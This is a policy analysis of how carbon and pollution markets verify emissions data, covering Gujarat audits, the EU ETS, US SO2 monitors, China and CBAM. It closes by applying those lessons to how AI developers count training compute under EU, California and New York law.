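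The bonuses can't have worked through money alone, though. The researchers estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. An auditor who did the work and earned the top rate of 52,500 rupees therefore kept 26,500, while one who invented the readings without visiting the plant and landed in the bottom quarter kept all 35,000. If auditors became more honest, it was probably because they feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, or didn't want the regulator to see a poor score.

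Back-checks may have had some effect of their own. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately when the colleges had recently visited their clients. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

They also give reasons why the parts should need one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins auditors business, which works against the back-checks. With random assignment alone, auditors could still take bribes, or skip the measurements if the fee is too low. Higher fees without checks would give auditors more money but no added reason to report accurately. In January 2015 the regulator made random assignment and back-checks part of its rules for environmental auditors, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of this kind.

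The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution, but they stress that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if auditors began to collude with the colleges.

### What makes a paid verifier reliable

The Indian and Chinese systems differed in who hired the verifier and in whether anyone repeated its work.

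| System | Who chose and paid the verifier | Repeat checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2015 emissions | The firm | About a third of firms | No sign of collusion, in a weak test |
| China's national market, 2019 and 2020 emissions | The province | Ministry inspections, after verification | Two verifiers passed forged tests |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Very few | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
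| Gujarat, reformed system | Chosen at random, paid from a central fund | 20% of readings | About 5% falsely within the limit |

In China's national market, having someone other than the company pay the verifier wasn't enough to ensure accurate reports. In Beijing, companies paid their verifiers without visible harm, but the government repeated some of the checks. This suggests that repeat checks matter more than who pays, though the evidence is inconclusive because it comes from four cases in different industries, judged by different methods. The Gujarat results show that certifying auditors, limiting their years of service and threatening to expel them do little when plants choose their auditors and nobody repeats the measurements.

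Repeat checks don't need to cover every visit. If each of an auditor's visits has a one in five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings at one plant will probably get away with it, but one who does so at ten plants has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. Sampling is therefore good at catching verifiers who cheat habitually, as long as the second team takes its own measurements. A team that only reviewed Zhongtan Nengtou's forged certificates might have confirmed them. To remeasure something like the carbon in last year's coal, the second team needs a sample that the plant has kept.

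Being caught must also lose the verifier money, and how much it loses depends on the fee. Suppose a team in Gujarat audits 15 plants a year at 45,000 rupees each, and each audit costs it 40,000. Its profit is 75,000 rupees a year. Inventing the readings for one plant saves 26,000 rupees, but if there is a one in five chance that a back-check exposes this and leads to a two-year ban, the expected loss is 30,000. At the old price of 24,000 rupees, an honest audit lost money, so an auditor had to cheat, work at a loss or leave the business. The threat of a ban could not have made honest audits profitable.

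## How carbon markets replaced company estimates with verified figures

When European governments planned their allocations for 2008 to 2012, they had the verified emissions records they had lacked when planning the first phase. Plants' verified emissions for 2005 were about 4% below the allowances issued. The 27 governments (Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007) still proposed to issue 2,325 million allowances a year. Based on the figures in *Emissions Trading in Europe* (2008), that was slightly more than in the first phase and 9.6% more than their plants had emitted in 2005.

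*Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II* (Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues, 2006) compared the national allocation plans then available with projected emissions in 24 scenarios, which combined different fuel prices, growth rates and models. If the European Commission accepted the plans and companies also used 100 million offset credits a year, there would be more allowances than companies needed in half of the scenarios, even if emitting cost nothing.

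### The Commission's formula

The Commission responded in November 2006 with a formula that it applied to every government's plan. The European Commission's *Assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) gives it as:

Maximum annual cap = (CIVE × GTD × CITD) + ADD

- CIVE, the corrected independently verified emissions, is what verifiers confirmed for 2005, plus the emissions of plants that had opted out of the first phase. If a plant had no verified report, the Commission counted its average allocation instead.
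- GTD, the growth trend, is the country's expected economic growth from 2005 to 2010, the middle year of the phase.
- CITD, the carbon-intensity trend, is the expected change in CO2 per unit of economic output over the same years. It is below 1 if the economy is getting cleaner.
- ADD is the emissions of combustion plants that the scheme had not covered before.

Slovakia's plants emitted 25.2 million tonnes in 2005. The Commission approved a cap of 30.9 million tonnes, or 25.2 × 1.324 × 0.875 + 1.7. The 1.324 reflects expected economic growth of 32.4%, and the 1.7 million tonnes was added for newly covered plants. The Commission didn't list the intensity trend for each country, so the factor of about 0.875 is inferred from the cap. Slovakia had asked for 41.3 million tonnes, 64% more than its plants had emitted.

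The formula used verified emissions instead of companies' own estimates of their past emissions, and a single set of forecasts instead of each government's optimistic ones for its industries. But the result still depended on those forecasts. If the Commission had expected Slovakia to grow by only 20%, the country's cap would have been 2.7 million tonnes lower. The Commission also used its own judgement when it assumed that carbon intensity would improve by half a percentage point a year more than its model predicted, because it expected fuel costs and public opinion to push companies to save energy.

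Using 2005 as the base year risked updating, but the Commission had little choice, because nobody had verified the figures for any earlier year. It checked that 2005 had been fairly typical and found that the EU's energy consumption had barely changed since 2004. The formula also set only national totals, the use of recent data that Grubb and Neuhoff had considered safer.

A separate test covered countries that were behind on their Kyoto targets. For example, if a government planned to buy 5 million tonnes of foreign credits a year but had no programme or budget for it, and the plants in the scheme produced 40% of national emissions, the Commission took 40% of that amount, or 2 million tonnes, off the cap.

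| Country | Verified emissions, 2005 (million tonnes) | Proposed cap (millions a year) | Approved cap (millions a year) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 242.4 | 246.2 | 246.2 | None |
| Germany | 474 | 482 | 453.1 | 6.0% |
| Poland | 203.1 | 284.6 | 208.5 | 26.7% |
| Estonia | 12.6 | 24.4 | 12.7 | 47.8% |
| Latvia | 2.9 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 55.5% |
| All 27 countries | 2,122 | 2,325 | 2,081 | 10.5% |

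The Commission cut 244 million allowances a year, which brought the cap to 1.9% below verified 2005 emissions, or 4.4% below on a like-for-like basis that counts the newly covered plants. Some governments, including France, didn't wait for a decision. France withdrew its first plan and applied the Commission's criteria itself, which lowered its total by about 22 million allowances a year, according to Schleich, Betz and Rogge (2007), in *EU Emission Trading*. They concluded that the Commission had made the scheme much more effective, but that companies could use so many outside credits that the scheme would probably require few emission cuts within the EU.

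### Poland and Estonia win in court

Seven central and eastern European governments sued the Commission over its cuts. Poland's case shows how much a government gained from controlling the data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2012), Poland submitted its plan on 30 June 2006 without the tables of past emissions and forecasts, which it promised to send later. On 30 August the Commission asked for more information within ten working days, and Poland replied on 29 December. The judges held that the Commission's three months to object began in June, when it received the incomplete plan, and were paused by its August letter.

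On 23 September 2009 the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decisions on Poland and Estonia. The court's *Le Tribunal annule les décisions de la Commission concernant les plans nationaux* (2009) explains that only a national government could decide how many allowances to issue. The Commission could compare a plan with the directive's criteria and reject it, but it had to give reasons, and doubts about the reliability of a country's data were not enough. It also could not replace a government's figures with the results of its own method. The Commission argued that treating countries equally required a single method, but the judges answered that this would give it a central role that lawmakers had never granted.

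So the Commission had better figures than the governments but could not legally require them to use those figures. For Poland, 76 million allowances a year were at stake, worth about €1 billion at that autumn's price of roughly €13 each.

Poland gained almost nothing from its victory. In December 2009 the Commission rejected both plans again, mainly because their totals were too high (European Commission, 2009). This time it did not name an acceptable total. Under the directive, a government could not make its final allocation while the Commission's objections stood, so holding out left Polish companies uncertain. In April 2010 Poland submitted a new plan with the 208.5 million allowances a year that the Commission had demanded in 2007, and changed only some technical rules about a reserve, EUbusiness reports.

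Estonia held out longer. It sent a new plan in February 2011, which the Commission also rejected because it gave plants more allowances than they were likely to need, according to Mondo Visione. In December 2011 the Commission approved a lower total in line with its recommendations, according to MLex's *EC Statement* (2011). In March 2012 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeals.

The Commission could therefore obtain a realistic figure by refusing a plan, but this took up to five years. The Commission would have saved most of that time if the 2003 directive had included a rule on whose data to use when the two sides disagreed.

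### Monitoring plans, accredited verifiers and yearly reports

The formula could rely on the 2005 figures because the scheme required every plant to report its emissions each year and have an outside firm verify them. Before a plant emits anything, its operator writes a monitoring plan stating which fuels and materials it will measure, which meters and laboratories it will use, and how it will calculate emissions from the results. The national authority must approve the plan, so the operator can't choose a convenient method after seeing the numbers.

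At the end of the year, the operator writes its report and a verifier checks it against the plan and the underlying records. The report is due by 31 March. The deadline for surrendering allowances was 30 April until 2023 and has been 30 September since 2024. If an operator fails to submit a satisfactory report, it can't transfer allowances to anyone else, and the authority estimates its emissions conservatively. Since 2008 the penalty for each missing allowance has been €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and the operator must still surrender the allowance.

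Larger plants must measure more precisely. A plant that emits more than 500,000 tonnes a year must normally know how much coal it burned to within 1.5%, while the lowest level of precision permits an error of 7.5%. For a plant emitting 1 million tonnes, those margins are 15,000 and 75,000 tonnes, or about €1 million and €5 million at €70 per allowance. Operators must correct the errors that verifiers find, but a verifier can still approve a report if the uncorrected errors add up to less than 5% of emissions, or 2% at the largest plants.

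Until 2012 each country decided how to approve verifiers, within common guidelines. Two regulations made the rules binding and uniform from 2013. Verifiers now need accreditation from a national body, which reviews their files, watches them at work and can suspend them. A verifier may not check a plant it has advised.

European operators still choose and pay their verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. National authorities review reports and inspect some plants, but no second team routinely repeats the measurements. Operators responsible for about 99% of emissions surrender their allowances on time, which shows that companies pay for the emissions they report but doesn't show that the reports are right. European plants may report more accurately than Gujarat's because fuel suppliers keep invoices that an operator can't easily alter, while no outside party holds a similar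 record of a dust reading.

The cost per tonne was highest for small emitters. Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria surveyed Irish companies for *Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS* (2010) and found that taking part in the first phase cost the largest emitters a few cents per tonne of CO2 and the smallest about €2. Since 2013, governments have been able to exempt plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year if other policies require equivalent cuts. Small plants produce only a small share of emissions, so the system still covers most emissions without them.

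### One cap and common benchmarks

In 2009, while the Polish and Estonian cases were still in progress, the EU passed a law replacing national plans with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. The cap started at 2,084 million allowances and fell by 38 million a year. Governments could no longer argue for a higher total, because the law derived the cap from the allowances issued for 2008 to 2012. Verified emissions for 2005 therefore still influence today's cap through the 2006 formula.

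Power stations had to buy most of their allowances from 2013, with temporary exceptions in some poorer member states. A company that gets no free allowances has nothing to gain from inflating its baseline, so this change removed a problem that verification could only reduce.

Industrial plants kept their free allowances, but governments now calculated them from output and a product benchmark, such as the one for clinker. Suppose a cement plant makes 1 million tonnes of clinker and emits 850,000 tonnes of CO2, but reports past emissions of 900,000 tonnes. The overstatement would earn the plant up to 50,000 extra allowances if they were based on past emissions, but none under the clinker benchmark. The plant could exaggerate its output instead, but sales records make output easier to check.

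Companies' figures still went into the benchmarks. Industry associations collected plants' emission rates for 2007 and 2008. In an industry with 100 plants, a benchmark set at the average of the best 10% depends on only ten of them. If one of the ten overstated its emissions by 10%, the benchmark would rise by about 1%, and all 100 plants would get 1% more allowances, so competitors would have no reason to complain. The EU required independent verification of the data for this reason, and it now updates the benchmarks every five years. After the first update, based on data for 2016 and 2017, the clinker benchmark fell from 0.766 to 0.693 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker.

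Poland also challenged the benchmarks, arguing that they were unfair to countries that burn coal because the Commission had based them on gas. About 90% of Poland's electricity came from coal, according to the BBC's *EU court rebuffs Poland over CO2 emissions*. In March 2013 the General Court, the new name of the Court of First Instance, rejected the challenge (Agence Europe's *Poland unsuccessful on allocation of free emissions quotas in 2013* (2013)). The same court had ruled in 2009 that the Commission could not impose one method on all countries, but by the time the Commission adopted the benchmarks in 2011, the law required it to do so.

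### Instruments in the chimney

Fuel records work well for calculating CO2 emissions, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves through the chimney, but they don't work for sulphur dioxide, because a scrubber can remove more than 90% of the sulphur first. So when the United States Congress created a market for sulphur dioxide in 1990, it required power stations to install continuous monitors. These measure the concentration of the gas and the flow rate of the exhaust. The plant multiplies the two to get its emissions for every hour, and sends the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each quarter.

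A company could still benefit from a monitor that broke down at the right time. American rules deal with this by filling the gaps with figures that get worse for the company as the monitor gets less reliable:

| Share of time the monitor has worked | Length of the gap | Figure used for the missing hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 measured hours |
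| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | At least the 95th percentile of those hours |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of those hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

A company therefore pays almost nothing for a short monitor failure, but if its monitor fails often, it pays for pollution it may not have emitted. In most cases, technicians must also compare each monitor with reference instruments at least once a year. Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues (2000) estimated in *Markets for Clean Air* that monitoring made up about 7% of companies' compliance costs in the programme's early years.

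The American programme also avoided the baseline problem. It based allowances mainly on the fuel plants burned from 1985 to 1987. Power companies had reported this to the federal government for other purposes, before they knew that allowances would depend on it.

The best evidence of what automatic measurement can reveal comes from China, where local governments ran the air quality monitors in cities and their officials' careers depended partly on the results. From 2012, the central government automated the monitors in stages and had the data sent directly to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings of 654 stations just before and after the change. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier on the day each station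 switched, so the old figures must have been too low. The increase was largest in poorer and more polluted cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that the false figures had kept them from protecting themselves.

In this case, a government had been misreporting to a higher level of government, so the study doesn't show how much companies understate. It also can't separate deliberate falsification from poor manual work, although honest mistakes should not all have been in the same direction.

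Automatic monitors do not rule out fraud. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared chimney monitors at Chinese power stations with satellite measurements. When tougher limits took effect in July 2014, the monitors recorded a fall in sulphur dioxide of about 14%. The satellite measurements largely confirmed the fall in regions with moderate limits, but not in those with the strictest. Plants in the strictest regions had the most to gain from low readings, and they owned the monitors.

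Since 2013, the EU has accepted continuous measurement of CO2 on equal terms with calculation from fuel use, but few plants use it. Calculation is cheaper and often at least as accurate, because the speed of gas in a wide chimney is hard to measure. The EU does require continuous monitoring of nitrous oxide from chemical plants, since operators can't calculate those emissions from their purchases.

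### China after the forged coal tests

After exposing forged coal tests in 2022, China's environment ministry began requiring power companies to upload coal test results and supporting records to a national platform within 40 days of the end of each month, and to keep coal samples for possible retesting. Laboratories can therefore no longer backdate a year of reports the following spring. City, provincial and national officials each review the data, and software flags implausible values.

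The ministry also reduced the incentive to forge measurements. In March 2022 it lowered the default carbon content of coal by 8%, so a plant lost less by admitting it had no measurements.

Tougher penalties took longer because the ministry couldn't set large fines through its own rules. State Council regulations that took effect on 1 May 2024 introduced these penalties. A company that falsifies its data now loses its illegal gain and pays a fine of five to ten times that amount. If the gain is below 500,000 yuan or there is none, the fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan. Managers can be fined personally, and a company that refuses to correct its report loses 50% to 100% of the next year's allowances. Laboratories and verifiers that issue false reports also face fines, and their staff can lose the right to do such work. A firm that verifies reports in a province may no longer write them for companies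 there.

The Inner Mongolian plant that stood to gain 100 million yuan would face a new fine of between 500 million and 1 billion yuan, compared with an old maximum of 30,000. Misreporting would become unprofitable once the chance of detection rose above about 17% at the lower fine, or 9% at the higher one. This assumes that officials can work out how much the company gained, which requires a reliable estimate of its true emissions.

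In 2025 China extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium, adding about 1,500 companies. The market now covers around 3,700 companies and over 60% of national CO2 emissions. For 2024, the new companies' first year, the government gave them exactly as many allowances as their verified emissions. A company that hid a tonne would have needed one fewer allowance but also received one fewer, so companies could learn to measure their emissions without a reason to underreport. This protection weakens as allocations begin to depend on how a company's emissions compare with those of its competitors. If officials use the early data to set later benchmarks, companies also have a reason to overstate their early emissions.

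Data quality in 2026 therefore differs between industries. Power companies have reported monthly for several years. The newer industries have less practice, and their emissions are more complicated because they come from chemical reactions as well as fuel. The ministry reports marked improvement since 2022, but outsiders can test little of this claim because companies publish only part of their data. China plans to introduce absolute caps, beginning around 2027 with industries whose emissions are stable. A cap based on reported emissions gives a whole industry a reason to overstate them.

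### Default values that make measurement pay

China's coal default was meant to encourage testing, and the EU now uses the same method on foreign companies that it can't inspect freely. Its carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the CO2 emitted in making these goods. Importers reported emissions but paid nothing during a trial period from October 2023 to December 2025. The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026.

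An importer can use the producer's own figure if an accredited verifier has confirmed it. Otherwise a default value applies, which is usually the product's average emission rate in the country of origin plus a mark-up. The mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, but only 1% for fertilisers. If the EU has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest rates.

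Suppose a country has three steel mills of equal size that emit 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The average is 2.0, so the default is 2.2 with a 10% mark-up and 2.6 with 30%. The table shows what an importer saves on each tonne of steel by using a verified figure, at a carbon price of €70 per tonne of CO2.

| Mill's emissions per tonne of steel | Saving with a 10% mark-up | Saving with a 30% mark-up |
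|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tonnes | €49 | €77 |
| 2.0 tonnes | €14 | €42 |
| 2.5 tonnes | −€21 | €7 |

With a 10% mark-up, the dirtiest mill does better by not reporting its emissions, and the EU undercharges for its steel. With 30%, all three mills have a reason to measure. A mill with average emissions that exports 100,000 tonnes would save €4.2 million a year by doing so, far more than verification is likely to cost. The levy is reduced to reflect the free permits that European producers still receive, but the reduction is mostly a fixed amount per tonne of steel, so each extra tonne of CO2 in the figure still adds about the full carbon price.

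A high default works like the American rule for missing hours, but it also gives companies more to gain from falsifying a measurement. China announced its coal default too late for many plants to test their coal honestly. The EU published the principle years ahead, giving honest producers time to install meters. The EU system is weakest at verification in countries where European officials have little power.

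A producer can also lower its bill without reporting false figures, by sending steel from its cleanest mill to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. It will not be clear how many importers choose verified figures until they file their first annual declarations, due by 30 September 2027.

### What the repairs left undone

Verified figures did not prevent another surplus of allowances. The 2006 formula relied on growth forecasts that proved far too high after the financial crisis. It assumed that Latvia's economy would grow by 50% between 2005 and 2010, but its output fell by more than a tenth in 2009 alone. Emissions from plants in the European market fell by 11.6% that year. Companies also used about a billion credits from outside the market between 2008 and 2012. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and an allowance cost around €4.

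This time the Commission could see the surplus growing, because it had verified emissions figures every spring. Since 2019, a reserve has used those figures to calculate when too many allowances are in circulation and has withdrawn some automatically. More than 1.1 billion allowances were still in circulation at the end of 2024.

Public data also remain inconsistent. The EU publishes emissions in the carbon market's transaction log and in a separate register of industrial pollution, and the figures for the same site often differ. The log doesn't count CO2 from burning sustainable biomass, while the register does. A paper mill that emits 400,000 tonnes from gas and 150,000 from wood may therefore appear as 400,000 tonnes in the log and 550,000 in the register. The two sources also define a site's boundaries differently. Neither figure is false, but outsiders who want to check one source against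 the other first have to reconcile them plant by plant.

Carbon markets took years to fix their emissions data. Europe had its first verified emissions data in 2006, a cap based on it in 2008, and binding rules for verifiers in 2013. China opened its first pilot market in 2013 but did not have fines large enough to deter a power company until 2024. The American sulphur market was quicker because Congress made measurement a condition of trading. The law passed in 1990, the first plants had to have monitors by November 1993, and the market's first compliance year was 1995.

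## Training compute: how AI developers count it and what regulators can check

AI laws impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and they leave the counting to the developer. The American sulphur market, by contrast, relied from the start on instruments that measured emissions.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies this rule. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier model in almost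 identical words.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 3% of global turnover |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | 3% of global turnover |
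| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model, incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a frontier AI framework and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus registration above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller companies have duties but face no fines under these clauses. Even for large developers, the fines are modest. Suppose a developer just over the revenue threshold would save $2 million by keeping quiet, and would have to pay that amount plus a $1 million fine if the state found out. Keeping quiet would save it money on average if the chance of detection were below two in three. A state could lower that figure by charging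 several violations at once.

### Two ways of counting

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The Commission's guidelines accept two kinds of estimate. The first starts from the hardware:

Compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it really achieves. The other estimate starts from the model. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about two operations on the way forward, when the model makes a prediction, and about four on the way back, when training corrects it. This gives:

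Compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 model of 2024 to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission rates that chip at 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 35%. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50%, which would give 5.5 × 10²⁵, or 45% more. (Meta's chip-hours may also include work that the second formula leaves out.)

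Utilisation is the hardest of these figures to check. The usual monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be 95% while the chip achieves only a third of its peak speed. The guidelines call for "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether that is the share of time or the share of peak speed.

A chip's peak speed also depends on which rating is used. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) rates the H100 at 133.8 trillion operations a second, far below the Commission's figure for the same chip. Both numbers come from Nvidia, but the higher one counts the special circuits for multiplying matrices, which do most of the computation in AI training. A developer that used the lower rating would report about 14% of the compute it would report with the higher one.

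The formula based on parameters is also easy to misapply, because it works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if 37 billion parameters are counted, which is well below the EU threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ if all 671 billion are counted, which is well above it.

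### What counts as training

Developers now train a model in stages. After the main run, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its score. They may also train it partly on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it said that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training.

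The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. Compute that the developer adds after release counts towards the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after it goes on sale.

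A hypothetical developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It had another model of the same size generate 4 trillion tokens of synthetic text and kept a tenth of them. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. The developer then fine-tuned the model on 50 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generated 1.5 trillion tokens, and the developer trained it on them. The developer had also abandoned an earlier run after 2.5 trillion tokens, but learned from it which settings to avoid.

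| Compute (10²⁴ operations) | Only what the state laws list | Commission's guidance | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Synthetic data | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Abandoned run | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | 9.6 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The Commission's guidance puts the model just above the EU threshold, which is 10 on this scale. A developer that forgot to count the synthetic data would put it below. The state laws require the count to include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". They don't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs, and they give no method or margin of error. For a model ten times as large, a California developer could therefore arrive at 9.6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the law didn't apply, while the Commission's method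 would give 1.04 × 10²⁶.

Utilisation matters more than any of these choices. If the pre-training run used 10,000 H100 chips for 28 days, it took about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilisation. At 45%, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and pre-training alone exceeds the threshold.

Developers can also keep the count down by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines don't count the compute that went into the larger model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a small copy that took 8 × 10²⁴. The copy is below the EU threshold. California's law would still cover the company because of the larger model, since the law depends on whether a company has ever trained a frontier model.

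### A 30% margin and a two-week deadline

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the model in the table, whose compute under the guidance was 1.04 × 10²⁵, any estimate between 8.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ meets that standard. A developer that chose the lowest figure within the margin could use almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations without reporting a figure above the threshold. Doing so deliberately would breach the guidelines, since the figure wouldn't be the developer's best judgement. But officials would need the developer's working papers to show that, and under the guidelines the developer only has to keep those papers, not submit them.

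Europe's carbon market requires the largest plants to know how much coal they burned to within 1.5%, and an outside verifier checks the figure. The guidelines allow a wide margin for compute estimates and don't require anyone outside the company to check them. The margin is wide for a practical reason, since developers must estimate a model's compute before they train it. They have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how large the run will be. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep tracking the compute they actually use and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

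The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes how the developer arrived at it. Developers send it through a secure online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company, and the duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the compute threshold. A developer may also argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but it has to prove this and carry out its duties in the meantime. The Commission can withdraw its consent if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

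### Regulators that must know the figure before they can ask for it

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company and then demands the company's records. Kwon and Casper point out that this sequence fails for AI systems that a developer uses only in-house. Whether the law covers the developer depends on facts such as training compute, and the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would let officials request code, training data and the model itself from covered developers, but officials would first have to know which developers it covers. A company could run a powerful system internally for years, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

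California's law has the same gap. It has no register of developers, and the public report it requires for each new model includes the release date, languages and intended uses but not the training compute. A company that concludes its model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't have to tell anyone. The law protects whistleblowers, but only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude the engineers who book the chips.

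According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the legislature removed some checks from the bill before passing it, including independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. It also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

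New York added a register through the RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large frontier developers must file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. A company that doesn't file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, pays $1,000 a day. The new oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It has since opened registration, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

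Under the act, the statement must name the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. It need not give a compute figure, although the office may ask for more. Kwon and Casper consider the register a partial answer, because it identifies developers but not the systems they run. Also, only companies that think the law covers them have to register, so a company whose own count comes to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations stays off the list, and the register does not distinguish it from a company that has never trained a model.

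Carbon regulators avoided this problem by using a test that an inspector can check. The European carbon market covers any power station whose boilers have a heat input of more than 20 megawatts, however little fuel it burns. The United States briefly had a similar rule for AI. A presidential order of October 2023 told companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100 chips, as well as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A state could revive the idea by making every company with a large cluster declare the size of its biggest training run, including companies that say they are below the training compute threshold.

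The EU's lower threshold helps regulators check some compute claims. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, normally one above 10²³ operations, must document it, including its training compute, and show the documentation to the AI Office on request. So the office can question a developer that claims 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the higher threshold. The requirement doesn't help with a model that never reaches the market.

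### What outside records can show

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, Christoph argues that outsiders can verify compute much as they can measure carbon at the smokestack. He stresses that cloud providers already log usage by the chip-hour.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours a customer paid for | Utilisation; whether the chips trained a model or served users; work on the company's own chips |
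| Chip sales | How many chips a company could have | What it did with them; chips it rented or designed itself |
| Electricity use | The size of a data centre and how hard it ran | Which model, if any, it was training |
| Independent estimates | The rough scale of well-known models | Models nobody outside has heard of |

Cloud bills are most useful for showing that a company has not crossed a compute threshold. An H100 chip running at its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 2.8 million hours to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a developer's bills add up to 2 million hours and it has no other chips, it can't have crossed the threshold, whatever its utilisation. But the hypothetical model's pre-training run took 6.7 million chip-hours, which would allow anything up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To calculate the actual figure, a regulator needs the utilisation, which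 only the company has measured. The regulator is in the same position as a Chinese official who knew how much coal a plant had bought but not how much carbon the coal contained. (A regulator could assume a high utilisation unless the company supplies its logs, as China and the EU do with default values for carbon.) Google, Meta and xAI also train models in their own data centres, for which there are no cloud bills.

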